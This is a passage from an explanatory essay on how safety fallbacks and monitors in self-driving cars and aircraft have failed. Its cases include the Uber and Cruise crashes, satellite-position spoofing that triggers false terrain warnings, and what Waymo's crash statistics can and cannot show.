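To prevent false interventions, Uber's own software also held back hard braking for one second after identifying an emergency, while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator time to act. The software identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 43 mph about 22 m from the pedestrian. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 8 m/s, ignoring any delay in the brakes. The car hit her at 39 mph, or about 17 m/s.

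The operator was the only remaining safeguard, and she had been looking at her phone. The board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and criticised Uber for inadequate safety procedures and oversight. The case shows what can happen when a company removes a layer and relies on a person who has little to do for most of the journey.

### The pull-over that dragged a pedestrian

In Cruise's October 2023 accident in San Francisco, a fallback worked as designed but in the wrong situation. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, then stopped with her underneath.

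After a collision, the software had to choose between staying put and pulling over to clear the lane. An engineering review that Cruise commissioned from the consultancy Exponent found that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, dragging the woman about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because the software detected a problem with the wheels' movement, not because it had recognised that she was there, although her legs had been visible to one of the car's cameras.

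Clearing a lane is usually safer than blocking it, but moving the car is safe only if nobody is under or against it. The software moved the car without confirming this. A layer that checked only for obstacles around the vehicle could have approved the same command.

Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar collision. It told the US road-safety regulator that, without the change, a collision in which the car risked causing serious injury by moving afterwards might recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Such a hazard would rarely occur by chance even in a large test programme.

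The case also shows that service records can be unreliable evidence. Cruise's first written report to the regulator left out the dragging, and the company later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report. Unless investigators can obtain the recordings, they have to rely on the operator's account of how a fallback behaved.

### False positions and terrain warnings

Interference with satellite navigation has tested a monitor on airliners in ordinary service. The monitor compares the aircraft's position with a terrain map and warns the crew to pull up if the ground ahead is too close. Unlike Auto GCAS, it cannot move the controls. If a false satellite position places the aircraft near a mountain, the monitor can sound a warning at cruising altitude, even though the aircraft is far above the ground.

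OPSGROUP, an association of pilots and other flight staff, estimated in a 2024 report that false satellite positions affected about 300 flights a day early that year and about 1,500 a day by August. Most of the interference came from conflict zones and was probably not aimed at airliners. Crews reported false terrain warnings, some of which continued long after the aircraft had left the affected area because the system had not recovered from the false data.

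A crew at 37,000 feet can safely ignore a warning to pull up. On an approach through cloud near mountains, the same warning may be true, and the crew has only seconds to decide. Some crews switch off the map-based warnings when they expect interference, which stops the false alarms but also removes protection against the accidents the system was built to prevent. An attack on the data can therefore defeat a monitor by causing false alarms that lead its users to ignore it or switch it off, even if it could still detect real dangers.

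An automatic layer with the same inputs would turn a false warning into a false manoeuvre. In a small example from the light-aircraft study by Hook and colleagues, ordinary satellite noise triggered a recovery beside a runway. A radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly, could expose some false positions. It would help less with terrain ahead of the aircraft, because it points down.

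### Why robotaxi crash rates do not isolate the layer

Waymo's fleet has by far the longest record of driving without a person at the wheel. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

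The published crash comparison is between human drivers and a complete robotaxi service, which includes the sensors, the learned driving software, any independent checks, the choice of roads, the maintenance and the remote staff. Suppose human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance, and the robotaxis had 18. Without the resilience layer, the robotaxis might have had 20 crashes, in which case the layer prevented 2, or 90, in which case it prevented 72. The published reduction is 82% in both cases, so it doesn't show how much the layer contributed.

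A layer can also cause crashes, for example when needless braking leads another driver to rear-end the car. The overall crash rate reflects both these crashes and the ones the layer prevents. To separate the two effects, Waymo would have to publish each intervention and the command the layer rejected, then simulate what would have happened without the intervention. Simulation is necessary because no operator could ethically run part of its fleet without the layer.

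The record also still covers few miles for judging the rarest accidents. US drivers have roughly 1.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, which would mean about three in 270 million miles. There is no sign that the fleet has faced a serious attack.

### What stopping costs

Crash rates leave out much of the harm from a cautious fallback, because a stopped car can cause problems without hitting anything. In 2023, San Francisco's fire department told state regulators that driverless cars had got in the way of its crews dozens of times, in some cases by stopping in front of fire engines.

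A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 revealed a different problem. Waymo's cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 such signals that day. But the cars sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. With signals out across much of the city, so many cars asked at once that replies came late. Cars waiting at junctions added to the congestion, and Waymo suspended the service.

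Each car's request was reasonable, and a test with one car would probably have found no fault. The fallback failed because all the cars relied on the same limited staff. A designer therefore has to test the fallback with the whole fleet in trouble at once, as well as with a single vehicle. Waymo said afterwards that it would give its cars more information about power cuts so that they could act more decisively.

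In 2024, Cruise recalled nearly 1,200 robotaxis because they could brake hard needlessly and without warning, which increased the risk of a collision from behind. An update reduced the unexpected braking, but any such change has to preserve the response to real hazards.

Other failures involve cars that keep driving when they should stop. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, after several had entered a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide but kept operating on city streets. By the end of the month, it had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).
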